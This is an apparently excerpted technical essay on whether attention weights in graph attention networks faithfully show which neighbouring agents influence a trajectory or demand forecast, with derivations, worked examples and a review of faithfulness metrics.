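# Do Attention Weights in Graph Neural Networks Show Which Agents Influence a Prediction?

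## Graph attention, interacting agents and the claim that attention shows influence

A graph attention network (GAT) is a neural network for data made of connected items, such as papers that cite one another, proteins that interact or cars that share a junction. For each item, the network computes a weighted sum of information from the items connected to it, and training determines how it sets the weights. Researchers use GATs to predict what an agent, such as a car, pedestrian, footballer or robot, will do next when other agents are present. Each connected agent gets one positive weight, and the weights add up to one. They look like a ranking of which agents influenced the prediction, and many researchers read them that way.

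Whether that reading is correct depends on how the model uses the weights and on what people mean by influence, which varies.

### How a scene becomes a graph

In a graph model of agents, each node is an agent with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its recent movement, and each edge joins two agents whose information the model may combine. *SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) presents a typical example for city traffic. Its nodes are cars, cyclists and pedestrians, described by position, heading and type, and an edge joins any two within 20 metres of each other in the last observed frame. On recordings of four German intersections, the model receives 3.2 seconds of movement and predicts the next 4.8.

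The target agent is the agent whose future the model is predicting, and its neighbours are the agents that share an edge with it. Each agent in the scene is the target in turn.

The designer chooses the rule for drawing edges, and this rule limits which agents can receive attention weights. In SCOUT, a lorry 25 metres away has no edge to the target and so no weight, however fast it is approaching. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026), a more recent trajectory forecaster, uses a stricter rule. It ranks the other agents by how near they were and how long they stayed in the target's field of view, then keeps only the top few. A missing weight therefore results from the designer's rule, unlike a small weight, which the trained network computes.

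### What one layer computes

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the layer that SCOUT and many other agent models use. The layer first multiplies every agent's feature vector $h$ by the same learned matrix $\mathbf{W}$. The product $\mathbf{W}h_j$ is the message that neighbour $j$ can pass on.

Next the layer gives each edge an attention score. It places the transformed vectors of target $i$ and neighbour $j$ end to end, takes the dot product with a learned vector $\mathbf{a}$, and applies LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size:

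$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\left[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j\right]\right)$$

(A revision of the network, GATv2, performs these operations in a different order.) A score can be any real number. The softmax function converts the scores in the target's neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

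Finally the layer multiplies each message by its weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The outcome is the target's new feature vector:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}h_j\right)$$

Veličković and colleagues included the target in its own neighbourhood, so the target's own history takes a share of the weight too.

For example, suppose a car has two neighbours, a cyclist and a parked van, and the scores are 1 for the car itself, 2 for the cyclist and 0 for the van. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If a second cyclist arrives and also scores 2, the first cyclist's weight drops to 0.40, although its score and message have not changed. This happens because the weights must sum to 1, so each neighbour's weight depends on the scores of the others. *TIGFlow-GRPO* treats this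 competition as a defect and replaces the softmax with a gate that lets several relevant neighbours contribute at once.

### Several heads, several layers

Most GATs run this computation several times in parallel. Each copy, or head, has its own $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, so it produces its own attention weights. Hidden layers concatenate the heads' outputs, and the final layer averages them. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made learning more stable. They used eight in the first layer of their model for Cora, a network of 2,708 documents linked by citations.

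A neighbour in such a model has one attention weight per head in every layer, so anyone who wants a ranking must decide how to merge them. To draw Cora, Veličković and colleagues added the weights over all eight heads and both directions of each edge. The drawing is readable but doesn't show which node attended to which. SCOUT uses three heads, and its prediction error was 25% higher with one head and 16% higher with four. When Carrasco and colleagues inspected its gradients, they found that one head dominated the final prediction. A plain average over heads would misrepresent such a model, though it may do less harm elsewhere. In *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), a method for coordinating agents, the heads had visibly different patterns, but their mean still showed a coherent pattern.

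One graph layer gives a target information from its neighbours, and a second adds information from the neighbours' neighbours, because each neighbour's vector already contains a mixture of the features around it. SCOUT has two graph layers, so a car 40 metres away can affect the target's prediction through another road user between them. The car has no edge to the target, so it has no weight among the target's attention weights. The road user between them does have one, but in the second layer that weight multiplies a mixture of its own features and other agents' features.

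### Where the claim comes from

The claim under test is that a larger attention weight on a neighbour means that the neighbour has a larger influence on the prediction. This claim slightly predates the GAT. A few months before the GAT, *VAIN* (Hoshen, 2017) used attention to predict which chess piece a player would move next and where footballers would be over the following four seconds. VAIN gives each agent a learned attention vector and sets the weight between two agents by how close their vectors are. Hoshen wrote that these weights "give a measure of the interaction between agents". An earlier passage in the paper is more guarded, saying that the scheme approximates a full model of pairwise interactions when the closeness of the vectors closely reflects the strength of the interaction. Whether this condition holds would need to be checked for each trained model.

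Veličković and colleagues cited VAIN as a related approach. They wrote that their attention scores "indicate the importance of node j's features to node i", and the term "importance" remained in use. They also wrote that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", but left proper interpretation, which would need knowledge of the dataset, for future work.

They did test whether learned weights improve accuracy. On a protein-interaction benchmark, their model reached an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.973. The same architecture with equal weights for all neighbours reached 0.934, and the best earlier method they could tune reached 0.768. Learning the weights therefore helped, but the equal-weight version already had most of the gain over the earlier method. Carrasco and colleagues found a larger benefit in traffic, where fixed weights based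 on distance gave 37% more error than learned attention. These results are good reasons to use attention, but they don't show whether the weights in any one scene rank the agents correctly by influence.

The claim also appears in agent prediction, in the SCOUT paper. Carrasco and colleagues drew the model's attention weights on four traffic scenes to show how much each interaction influenced the forecast. They compared the drawings with Integrated Gradients, a separate technique that attributes an output to inputs by accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, and reported similar results. However, they judged the agreement by eye on only four scenes and gave no figure for how close it was. In two of the scenes they also found connections to parked cars, and they suggested that the model treats parked cars as the edges of the road. That may be so, but one could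 find a similar explanation for almost any weight after seeing it.

Researchers still make the claim, often with less hedging than in 2017. In *VISTA*, da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle (2025) write that their pedestrian predictor's attention maps "reveal the pairwise influence structure steering each prediction". VISTA is a transformer in which every agent can attend to every other, so it is related to the GAT but is not one. The quantitative support they list for the maps is the collision rate among predicted pedestrians, which fell from 2.14% for a strong earlier model to 0.03% for VISTA on a dense-crowd benchmark. This is an impressive result about the predicted paths but weak evidence about the maps, because a model could keep its pedestrians apart through a computation that the maps summarise badly.

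In multi-agent control, papers apply this wording to GATs themselves. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) defines the attention weights as encoding "the relative contribution of neighbor j to node i". *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) describes a GAT layer as capturing "inter-agent influence" through the attention coefficient. Such sentences usually appear in a paper's background section, where writers don't have to defend them.

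Veličković and colleagues used "importance" to describe how heavily node $j$'s features count when a single layer updates node $i$. The later claim is about an agent's influence on the final forecast, which also depends on several heads, further layers and a decoder. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument, even if both are called "importance".

### Three things influence can mean

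Suppose a car is approaching a crossing when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the driver brakes. A van is parked on the far side. A model predicts the car's path from the last few seconds of the scene.

The driver braked because of the pedestrian, so she influenced the car's actual motion. But the model's forecast may not depend on her. If the car was already slowing in the observed frames, the model can extrapolate from the car's own motion, and deleting the pedestrian from the input would leave the forecast unchanged. The van had no effect on the driver, but deleting it might shift the forecast by a metre, in which case it influenced the model's output. Judging whether the van made the forecast better or worse requires knowing where the car went.

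So an agent can change the model's output, improve the model's accuracy, or affect the target in the world, and it can do any of these without the others. In real trajectory predictors, an agent can change the output without appearing to affect the target. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, removed agents from the inputs of several recent driving models. In one model, MTR, removing agents that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the target's behaviour still changed the prediction error by 12.7% on average.

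An agent's influence on the forecast also differed from its effect on accuracy. Another model, QEANet, had an average error of 1.053 metres with all surrounding agents present and 1.116 with none of them. When Jost and colleagues kept only the agents that helped, the error fell to 0.961, because many of the excluded agents had been making the forecast worse. They selected the helpful agents using the true future path, so the last figure is somewhat optimistic and doesn't estimate what a deployed model could achieve. When the team trained QEANet five times from different random starting points, the set of helpful agents differed between the five copies almost as much as chance would predict, even though the traffic was identical. At least in this model, whether an agent helped depended on the particular training run.

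Jost and colleagues scored the agents with Shapley values, which divide a quantity among the agents by averaging each agent's contribution over the possible subsets of the others. They chose to divide the prediction error. If they had chosen the predicted position, the same formula would have measured influence on the output. Readers therefore learn little from a paper's report of "the influence of each agent" unless it names the quantity.

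Attention maps make it easy to confuse different meanings of the weights, usually by treating them as facts about the world. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) apply graph attention to industrial control systems, where the nodes are sensors and controllers. In their subtitle, they promise to explain causalities with attention. But in their review of the field, they repeat a warning from earlier work that weights learned purely from data need not match the true causal or physical relationships, and may mislead an operator who assumes that they do.

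### Explanations that are faithful and explanations that convince

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. It should identify what influenced the output. GNNExplainer, a widely used tool for this, searches for the edges and features that most influence a graph network's prediction. It can do this even when the prediction is wrong.

Researchers dispute whether attention weights count as a post-hoc method. The taxonomy that Koistinen and colleagues report distinguishes post-hoc methods from intrinsic explanations, which arise from the model's own architecture. Attention seems intrinsic because the weights are part of the computation that produced the forecast, and *GContextFormer* (2025), another trajectory model, claims "built-in interpretability" based on its attention signals. But a weight inside a layer explains nothing until someone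 picks a layer, merges the heads and takes the largest weight to mark the most influential agent. These steps fit the description of a post-hoc method because they happen after training and leave the model unchanged.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that claims of inherent interpretability must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. They used attention as their example because work on language models had already cast doubt on its interpretability. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, describe the matter as still contested and use attention in their own graph network with that caveat.

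Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces a person. At the crossing, most viewers would find an attention map that highlights the pedestrian plausible. If the forecast depended on the van, the map is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes things worse because an engineer who trusts the map will not look for the van. The parked cars in SCOUT are the reverse case, since the attention weights on them look odd but may be faithful.

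Two of their rules follow from this. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to do so wouldn't need an explanation. The second is that an evaluation should not use human labels of the right answer, because they record what the model ought to have relied on. The second rule matters for agent models because comparing attention weights with human judgements of who affected whom tests for influence in the world. A model that relied on the wrong agents would fail this test even if its weights accurately showed which agents it used.

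Helping users perform better also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn which answers to trust, and their performance would improve, even though the highlighting would misrepresent what the system had done.

Faithfulness is hard to observe because nobody has a separate record of the model's reasoning to check an explanation against. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from task to task. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that any heat-map explanation, which gives each part of the input one number, assumes that the parts contribute independently. This assumption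 often fails for agents. For example, a model may predict braking if either of two pedestrians is on the crossing. When both are there, removing one doesn't change the prediction but removing both does, and a single number per pedestrian can't express that.

For reasons like these, Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, and that collecting counterexamples to one method after another was unproductive. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks or regions of the input space. For example, attention weights might be a decent guide to which agents influence a model's forecasts at quiet junctions, but a poor one in a crowded roundabout.

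## What the equations of graph attention imply about influence

A neighbour can have the largest attention weight and no effect on the output, and the equations show how this happens before anyone trains a model. The simplest case is one layer with one head. Write $v_k = \mathbf{W}h_k$ for the message of neighbour $k$ and $\alpha_k$ for its attention weight. Before the nonlinear function, the layer's output for the target is

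$$y = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

### Removing one neighbour

Suppose neighbour $j$ disappears from the scene. Its exponential drops out of the softmax. If the other scores stay as they were, each remaining weight grows from $\alpha_k$ to $\alpha_k/(1-\alpha_j)$, so that the weights sum to one again. The new output is the old one without $j$'s term, scaled up by the same factor:

$$y_{-j} = \frac{y - \alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

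Subtracting $y$ gives the removal effect:

$$y_{-j} - y = \frac{\alpha_j\,(y - v_j)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Researchers on language models have derived the same formula. A language model stores vectors for every token (a word or part of a word) it has processed, and when memory runs short, engineers want to delete the tokens whose removal changes the output least. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for a single token, and *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any set of tokens. The derivation in *PeekKV* (2026) requires $\alpha_j$ to be below one, since otherwise no weight remains to renormalise. A GAT with self-loops (edges from each node to itself) always meets that condition, because some of the weight goes to the target itself.

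The formula assumes that the remaining weights are rescaled and that their scores don't change. Deleting the message without rescaling the other weights gives a shift of $-\alpha_j v_j$ instead. The choice matters in practice. In language models, *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports that rescaling can substantially reduce how many tokens a model must keep. The scores stay the same in a first GAT layer, where each depends only on the target and one neighbour, provided that removing an agent doesn't change the other agents' features or edges. A rule that keeps only the nearest few agents breaks this condition, because removing one lets another in.

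The numbers below, for three neighbours A, B and C, are illustrative and do not come from a trained model. Each message is shown as one coordinate of a longer vector, the only coordinate the rest of the model uses.

| Neighbour | Weight | Message | Weight × message | Shift in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

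The output is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2. Agent A has twice the weight of B and six times that of C, yet removing it does not change the output. We can rewrite the removal effect as $\alpha_j(\bar{y}_{-j} - v_j)$, where $\bar{y}_{-j}$ is the weighted average of the other messages. For A, that average and A's own message are both 2, so the effect is zero. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states the general rule for tokens, which is that a token is important only if it gets a non-negligible weight and its value vector differs meaningfully from the current output.

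If A's message rose from 2 to 3 and the weights stayed fixed, the output would rise by 0.6, which is A's weight. The weight therefore equals the sensitivity of the output to A's message, a narrower quantity than the effect of A's presence.

Removing B and C together leaves the output at 2, although removing either one alone changes it. Removing A and B together raises it to 5. A therefore has no effect when the other agents are present but a large effect when B is missing. As with the two pedestrians on the crossing, a single number per agent can't represent this.

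Zhang and colleagues faced this problem because finding the best set of tokens to delete is computationally intractable, so they scored tokens one at a time. On small sets where they could check every combination, the error was typically no more than 16% above the minimum. That is reassuring for language models, but they drew the candidates from tokens with low weights. Their theoretical guarantee also requires individual removals to change the output in roughly the same direction. When a car has three or four neighbours, their weights are often large, and two neighbours may well push the forecast in opposite directions, as B and C do.

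The message term also matters in trained networks. Goel and colleagues added it to existing methods that chose tokens by attention weight alone. One of these methods, H2O, performed more than 30% better on a set of long-document tasks as a result.

### Weights that have to sum to one

Softmax makes the attention weights in a neighbourhood sum to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no neighbour matters. In a graph without self-loops, a lone neighbour gets a weight of 1 even if it is a parked car three lanes away. With self-loops, the network can nearly ignore the target's neighbours by putting almost all the weight on the target itself, but it has to learn to do so.

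*GATE* (Mustafa and Burkholz, 2024) tested whether graph attention networks can learn to ignore irrelevant neighbours. The experiment used Cora's citation graph, but gave each node a random label from seven classes and supplied that label as the node's input features. The neighbours' features carried no information about the answer, so the network only had to copy the node's input and ignore them. A one-layer network reached 99.8% test accuracy, but accuracy fell to 52.8% with two layers and 32.1% with five. These were GATv2 networks, so that revision of graph attention doesn't solve the problem.

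Mustafa and Burkholz explain that the network needs large attention parameters to make a neighbour's weight negligible beside the target's own, but in a network of several layers, gradient descent limits how far those parameters can grow. It is also hard to lower the relative weights in both directions along an edge, because a parameter change that lowers $j$'s relative weight for $i$ tends to raise $i$'s relative weight for $j$. They gave the target and its neighbours separate attention parameters, and the modified network reached 99.9% with both two and five layers.

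The experiment shows that a neighbour can receive substantial weight even when it has nothing to contribute to the right answer. This does not justify calling the weights in the failing networks unfaithful, because the irrelevant messages did enter the output and probably caused the failures.

The constraint also makes weights hard to compare between targets. A weight of 0.2 is an equal share among five agents but four times an equal share among twenty.

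### Paths around the neighbours

Attention weights may rank the neighbours correctly even when all of them have little influence on the prediction compared with the target's own features. Those features reach the output through the target's self-loop and, in many networks, also through a skip connection, which adds a layer's input directly to its output. An attention map leaves out the skip connection because no attention weight multiplies it.

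In *GraphToolbox*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) treated the 12 administrative regions of France as agents and trained a two-layer GATv2 to forecast each region's electricity demand, using a graph that joins nearby regions. They then replaced one region's inputs with their average over the test year and recorded how far each forecast moved. Replacing a region's own inputs moved its forecast by 662 megawatts on average, while replacing a neighbour's moved it by between 27 and 146. Four regions had only one neighbour, so that neighbour received all the attention that didn't go to the region itself, however little it affected the forecast.

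Traffic models could be similar, since a car's recent motion predicts much of its next few seconds. If so, a diagram that omits the self-loop and rescales the other weights would make the neighbours look responsible for a forecast based mostly on the car's own motion.

Bypasses can also make a network much more accurate. On roman-empire, a benchmark where connected nodes mostly have different labels, Mustafa and Burkholz's plain GAT reached 26.1% accuracy, against 65.1% for a network that ignored the graph. In a second set-up with skip connections, normalisation and other standard additions, GAT reached 80.9%. That set-up included all the additions at once, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the skip connections. But designers have good reason to include them, and the networks people want to explain will often have them.

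### Influence through the scores

A neighbour's features affect both its message and its attention score, so both change if the neighbour moves but stays in the graph. The removal formula applies only when the neighbour is removed from the graph.

The learned vector $\mathbf{a}$ has two halves, $\mathbf{a}_1$ for the target and $\mathbf{a}_2$ for the neighbour, so the score in the original GAT is

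$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}_1^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_i + \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j\right)$$

Differentiating the output with respect to the features of a neighbour $j$ other than the target gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} = \alpha_j\mathbf{W} + \alpha_j\, s_j\,(v_j - y)\,\mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}$$

where $s_j$ is the slope of LeakyReLU, either 1 or 0.2. The first term is the effect of changing the message while the weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the score, which moves weight between $j$ and everyone else. An attention map shows $\alpha_j$ and nothing else in this expression. The two terms can also have opposite signs, so a neighbour with a large weight may have little effect when it moves in a particular way.

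In the three-agent example, a small rise in B's score lowers the output at a rate of 0.3 per unit, and a small rise in C's score raises it at the same rate, although B has three times C's weight. Raising A's score does not change the output, because A's message equals the output.

Both terms contain $\alpha_j$, so small changes to a neighbour with a tiny weight have little effect unless its message is far from the output. Larger changes can have a large effect because softmax is exponential in the scores. If a neighbour has a weight of 0.01 and its score rises by 5, its weight becomes 0.60. A pedestrian standing on the pavement could therefore have a weight near zero even though the forecast would change a lot if she stepped into the road.

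### Mixed information in later layers

Because messages in a second layer are already mixtures, an agent's information can reach the target by several routes.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, traced these routes in a two-layer GAT trained on a synthetic graph of spreading infection. One edge into their chosen target appears twice. It has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first. But what the target receives in the first layer reaches its final vector through its own self-loop in the second, which also has a weight of 0.25. Most of that apparently dominant contribution is therefore gone by the end. (Shin and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights along each path.)

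In the French model, even a region two edges from the target, which gets no attention weight from it, changed the forecast by about 10 megawatts.

The removal formula is also no longer exact here. Removing an agent before the first layer changes the vectors of every agent connected to it, which changes the remaining scores and messages in the second layer. The formula still describes deleting one edge inside the second layer, but people rarely mean that by removing a car.

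Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ex-GraphRAG* that this repeated mixing leaves no closed-form way to divide a graph network's output among its nodes. They replaced the network with one whose output is a sum of terms, one per node, so that each node's contribution is exact. On a biomedical question-answering benchmark, the additive model's first answer was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a GAT. When they retrieved larger graphs with longer chains of facts, the additive model reached 29.3% and the best standard network reached 34.1%. They attribute the gap to interactions between nodes that an additive model can't represent. This would be a serious limitation in agent prediction, where interactions are usually the reason for using a graph.

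### The same ranking for every target

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) identifies a further limit of the original GAT, which it calls static attention. In the score above, the target's part, $\mathbf{a}_1^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_i$, is the same for all of its neighbours. Only $\mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j$ differs between them, and it doesn't depend on the target. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so neighbours with a higher $\mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j$ get larger weights whatever the target is, and the weights of targets that share neighbours rank those neighbours in the same order.

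The target can change how unequal its neighbours' weights are, but not their order. Suppose two neighbours contribute 3 and 1 to the score. If the target contributes 0, the scores are 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If it contributes −10, the sums are −7 and −9, which LeakyReLU turns into −1.4 and −1.8, and the weights become 0.60 and 0.40.

This restriction is strange for agents. Suppose two cars are at opposite ends of a street, both connected to the same two pedestrians, one near each car. A single GAT head with each agent's position as its features must rank the same pedestrian first for both cars. Different heads can rank the pedestrians differently, but each head's ranking is the same for all targets.

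GATv2 removes the limit by changing the order of operations:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}\left[h_i \,\|\, h_j\right]\right)$$

GAT applies $\mathbf{W}$ and then $\mathbf{a}$ with nothing between them, so together they act as a single linear map. GATv2 applies a nonlinear function between them, after combining the features of target and neighbour, which lets the score depend on how the two compare. Let $x$ be the car's position on the street and $z$ the pedestrian's, and let $\mathbf{W}$ produce the pair $x - z$ and $z - x$. With $\mathbf{a} = (-1, -1)$ the score is $-0.8\,|x - z|$, which is highest for the nearest pedestrian, so each car's own pedestrian now ranks first. Brody and colleagues proved more generally that, for any choice of a preferred neighbour for each target, some GATv2 layer gives that neighbour the highest score.

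They also built a task that requires this ability. Half the nodes carry a letter and a number, the other half carry only a letter, and the network has to find the number that goes with each letter. A GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head was perfect on both, with up to 100 letters.

On ordinary benchmarks the differences were smaller, and in some link-prediction tests a network with no attention beat both. Brody and colleagues suggest that GAT is sufficient when a problem has one global ranking of influential nodes. This may be true of some scenes. For example, an ambulance entering a junction with its siren on probably ranks first for every driver.

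Static attention also appears in trained forecasters. Campagne and colleagues trained a GAT on a second French graph, in which ten regions were connected to all the others. It gave those ten identical weights, to within 4 parts in 100 million, on every test day. When they trained a GATv2 on the same graph, the sending region still explained 94% of the variation in its weights. So although GATv2 can rank neighbours differently for each target, it may hardly do so after training.

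Whether a GAT's attention is static depends partly on its inputs, so pair-specific inputs are another way to avoid static attention. When Campagne and colleagues gave both networks a measure of how similar each pair of regions was, the attention weights became specific to the pair and followed that measure closely, but forecast accuracy didn't improve. In a traffic model, the distance between two agents could serve as the pair-specific input.

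### Including the size of the message

If influence depends on the message as well as the weight, an obvious fix is to measure both. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed using the norm (length) of the weighted message, $\lVert \alpha_j v_j \rVert$. A neighbour with a large weight but a message close to zero then gets a low score.

They applied it to BERT, a language model that often gives very large attention weights to the marker separating two passages. Earlier work had found that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues found the reason: the markers' message vectors are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weights are largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Because the weights must sum to one, BERT seems to put weight on the marker when there is no useful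 information to collect. A graph network might put weight on a parked car for the same reason.

Using the norm only partly fixes the problem. In the three-agent example, the norms are 1.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so A still ranks first although removing it has no effect, and B ranks last although removing it has the largest effect. This happens because the norm equals the size of the shift from deleting a message without rescaling the other weights, and doesn't measure how far the message is from the others.

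The norm also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to all three messages raises the output by 10 but leaves every removal effect unchanged. The norms become 7.2, 3.3 and 1.5, so B and C swap places. A later layer could subtract the 10 with a constant term and produce the same forecast, so two networks with identical behaviour can have different norm rankings. The expression $\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\lVert y - v_j\rVert$ is the better measure of the effect of removing a neighbour within one layer, and it needs no extra information.

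### When weight and influence agree

Within one layer, the order of the weights matches the order of the removal effects if all the messages are equally far from the output. It also matches if only two messages enter the sum, since each removal effect is then the weight times the distance between the two messages. The two orders tend to agree when the weights vary much more than the distances do. Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest this may be common. In BERT, message lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and for ordinary words they had almost no correlation with the weights.

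Small weights are safer to interpret than large ones. Removing a neighbour with a weight of 0.01 shifts the layer's output by only 1% of the distance between its message and the average of the others, so the effect is small unless its message is extreme. Removing a neighbour with a weight of 0.6 might have a large effect or, as with A, no effect.

In trained models, attention weights partly agree with measured influence. For the 24 edges in the French graph where a region had several neighbours, Campagne and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between attention and the measured effect on the forecast. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in winter to 0.81 in summer. When they trained the model three times, the correlations between runs were at least 0.93 for the attention rankings, but between 0.03 and 0.89 for the rankings by measured effect. Stable attention rankings are therefore poor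 evidence that the underlying influences are stable.

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports a stronger result for a different kind of network, which is designed to be interpretable and has edges that can join more than two nodes. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest learned weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour, though the effect was weaker on another dataset. Beating a random choice is also a modest standard, because a ranking can place a fairly influential neighbour first and still order the rest wrongly.

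## How faithfulness is measured

Nearly every test of faithfulness for graph networks changes the input and measures how the output changes. The tests differ in what they delete, what they put in its place and how they combine the results. Depending on these choices, the same attention weights in the same layer can pass one test and fail another. The worked example, in which neighbours A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the output is 2, is enough to show this.

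### Correlation with removal effects

The most direct test compares each neighbour's attention weight with its removal effect. If $F(G)$ is the model's output on the whole graph and $G \setminus j$ is the graph without neighbour $j$, the size of the removal effect is

$$r_j = |F(G) - F(G \setminus j)|$$

(He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, call the signed version occlusion and apply it to edges.) The researcher ranks the neighbours by weight and again by removal effect, then computes a rank correlation such as Spearman's:

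$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of neighbours, $d_j$ is the difference between neighbour $j$'s two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

The removal effects of A, B and C are 0, 0.43 and 0.33, so $\rho$ is −0.5. With three neighbours, $\rho$ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so one target is weak evidence and researchers have to combine many. Averaging the correlations over targets is safer than computing one correlation over all edges. Targets with two neighbours contribute large weights and probably large removal effects, while targets with twenty contribute small ones, so the correlation over all edges could be positive even if the weights ranked each target's neighbours at random.

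The result also depends on how many agents the test removes at once. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a measure called faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of a fixed size and correlates the change in the model's score with the summed attributions of each set. In the example, removing A and B shifts the output by 3, removing A and C shifts it by 1, and removing B and C doesn't shift it at all. The summed weights of these pairs are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which is the same order, so their rank correlation with the size of the shift is 1, even though the same weights rank the single agents badly.

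### Positive and negative fidelity

Fidelity metrics judge a set of edges or agents, called the explanation subgraph $G_S$. To test attention, a researcher might let $G_S$ contain the two neighbours with the largest weights. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, use these definitions:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)| \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)| \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$$

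Positive fidelity measures necessity and is high when removing the explanation from the input changes the output a lot. Negative fidelity measures sufficiency and is low when the explanation alone reproduces the output. Delta fidelity combines the two, and higher values are better.

| Explanation | Output with only these agents | Output without them | Negative fidelity | Positive fidelity | Delta fidelity |
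|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2.43 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| C | 5 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.33 | −2.67 |
| A and B | 1.67 | 5 | 0.33 | 3 | 2.67 |

Agent A alone reproduces the output exactly, yet removing it changes nothing, so it is a perfect explanation by negative fidelity but a worthless one by positive fidelity. Delta fidelity ranks A first among single agents, and A and B first among pairs. Someone who reported only delta fidelity would conclude that attention picks the best single agent and the best pair, even though removing A has the smallest effect of the three agents.

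Combining the same numbers in another way reverses this result. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) rescales sufficiency and necessity to lie between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a good result on one test mostly can't make up for a bad result on the other, as it can in delta fidelity. If we measure change by the shift in output, the rescaled scores are $\exp(-\mathrm{Fid}_-)$ and $1-\exp(-\mathrm{Fid}_+)$, and their harmonic mean is 0.36 for B, 0.08 for C and 0 for A. The characterization score in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) is similarly the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1-\mathrm{Fid}_-$.

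Papers also use the word fidelity for different quantities, so two papers' scores are comparable only if their formulas match. Azzolin and colleagues measure the change in the probability of the label the model predicted, while *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the probability of the true label. The two probabilities differ whenever the model is wrong. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) takes the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity from causal inference, and researchers estimate them by counting how often the predicted label stays the same or changes. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the plus sign for the test that keeps the explanation and the minus sign for the test that removes it.

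### The unfaithfulness score

Some models output a probability distribution, for example over actions or future positions. Kailas and colleagues compare the distribution for the whole graph with the distribution for the explanation alone:

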